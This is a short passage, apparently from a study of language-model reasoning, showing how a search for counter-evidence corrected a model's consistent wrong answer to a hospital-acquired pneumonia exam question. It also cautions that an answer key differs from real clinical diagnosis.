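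**Medicine.** The eight answers to the pneumonia question agreed because they all relied on the usual cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. None accounted for the week the patient had already spent in hospital. Each step of the reasoning looked sound, and more samples from the same model would probably have repeated the mistake. The search for counter-evidence exposed the mistake because one query was about pneumonia caught in hospital by stroke patients. After the model read the results, all eight new answers were *Staphylococcus aureus*, which matches the key. The same test did not change any of the eight answers to the IgA question.

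The answer key determines which answer to an exam question is correct, but for a real patient *Staphylococcus aureus* would be only a likely cause. Identifying the actual cause would take a laboratory culture, and even that can mislead if bacteria from the patient's mouth contaminate the sample.
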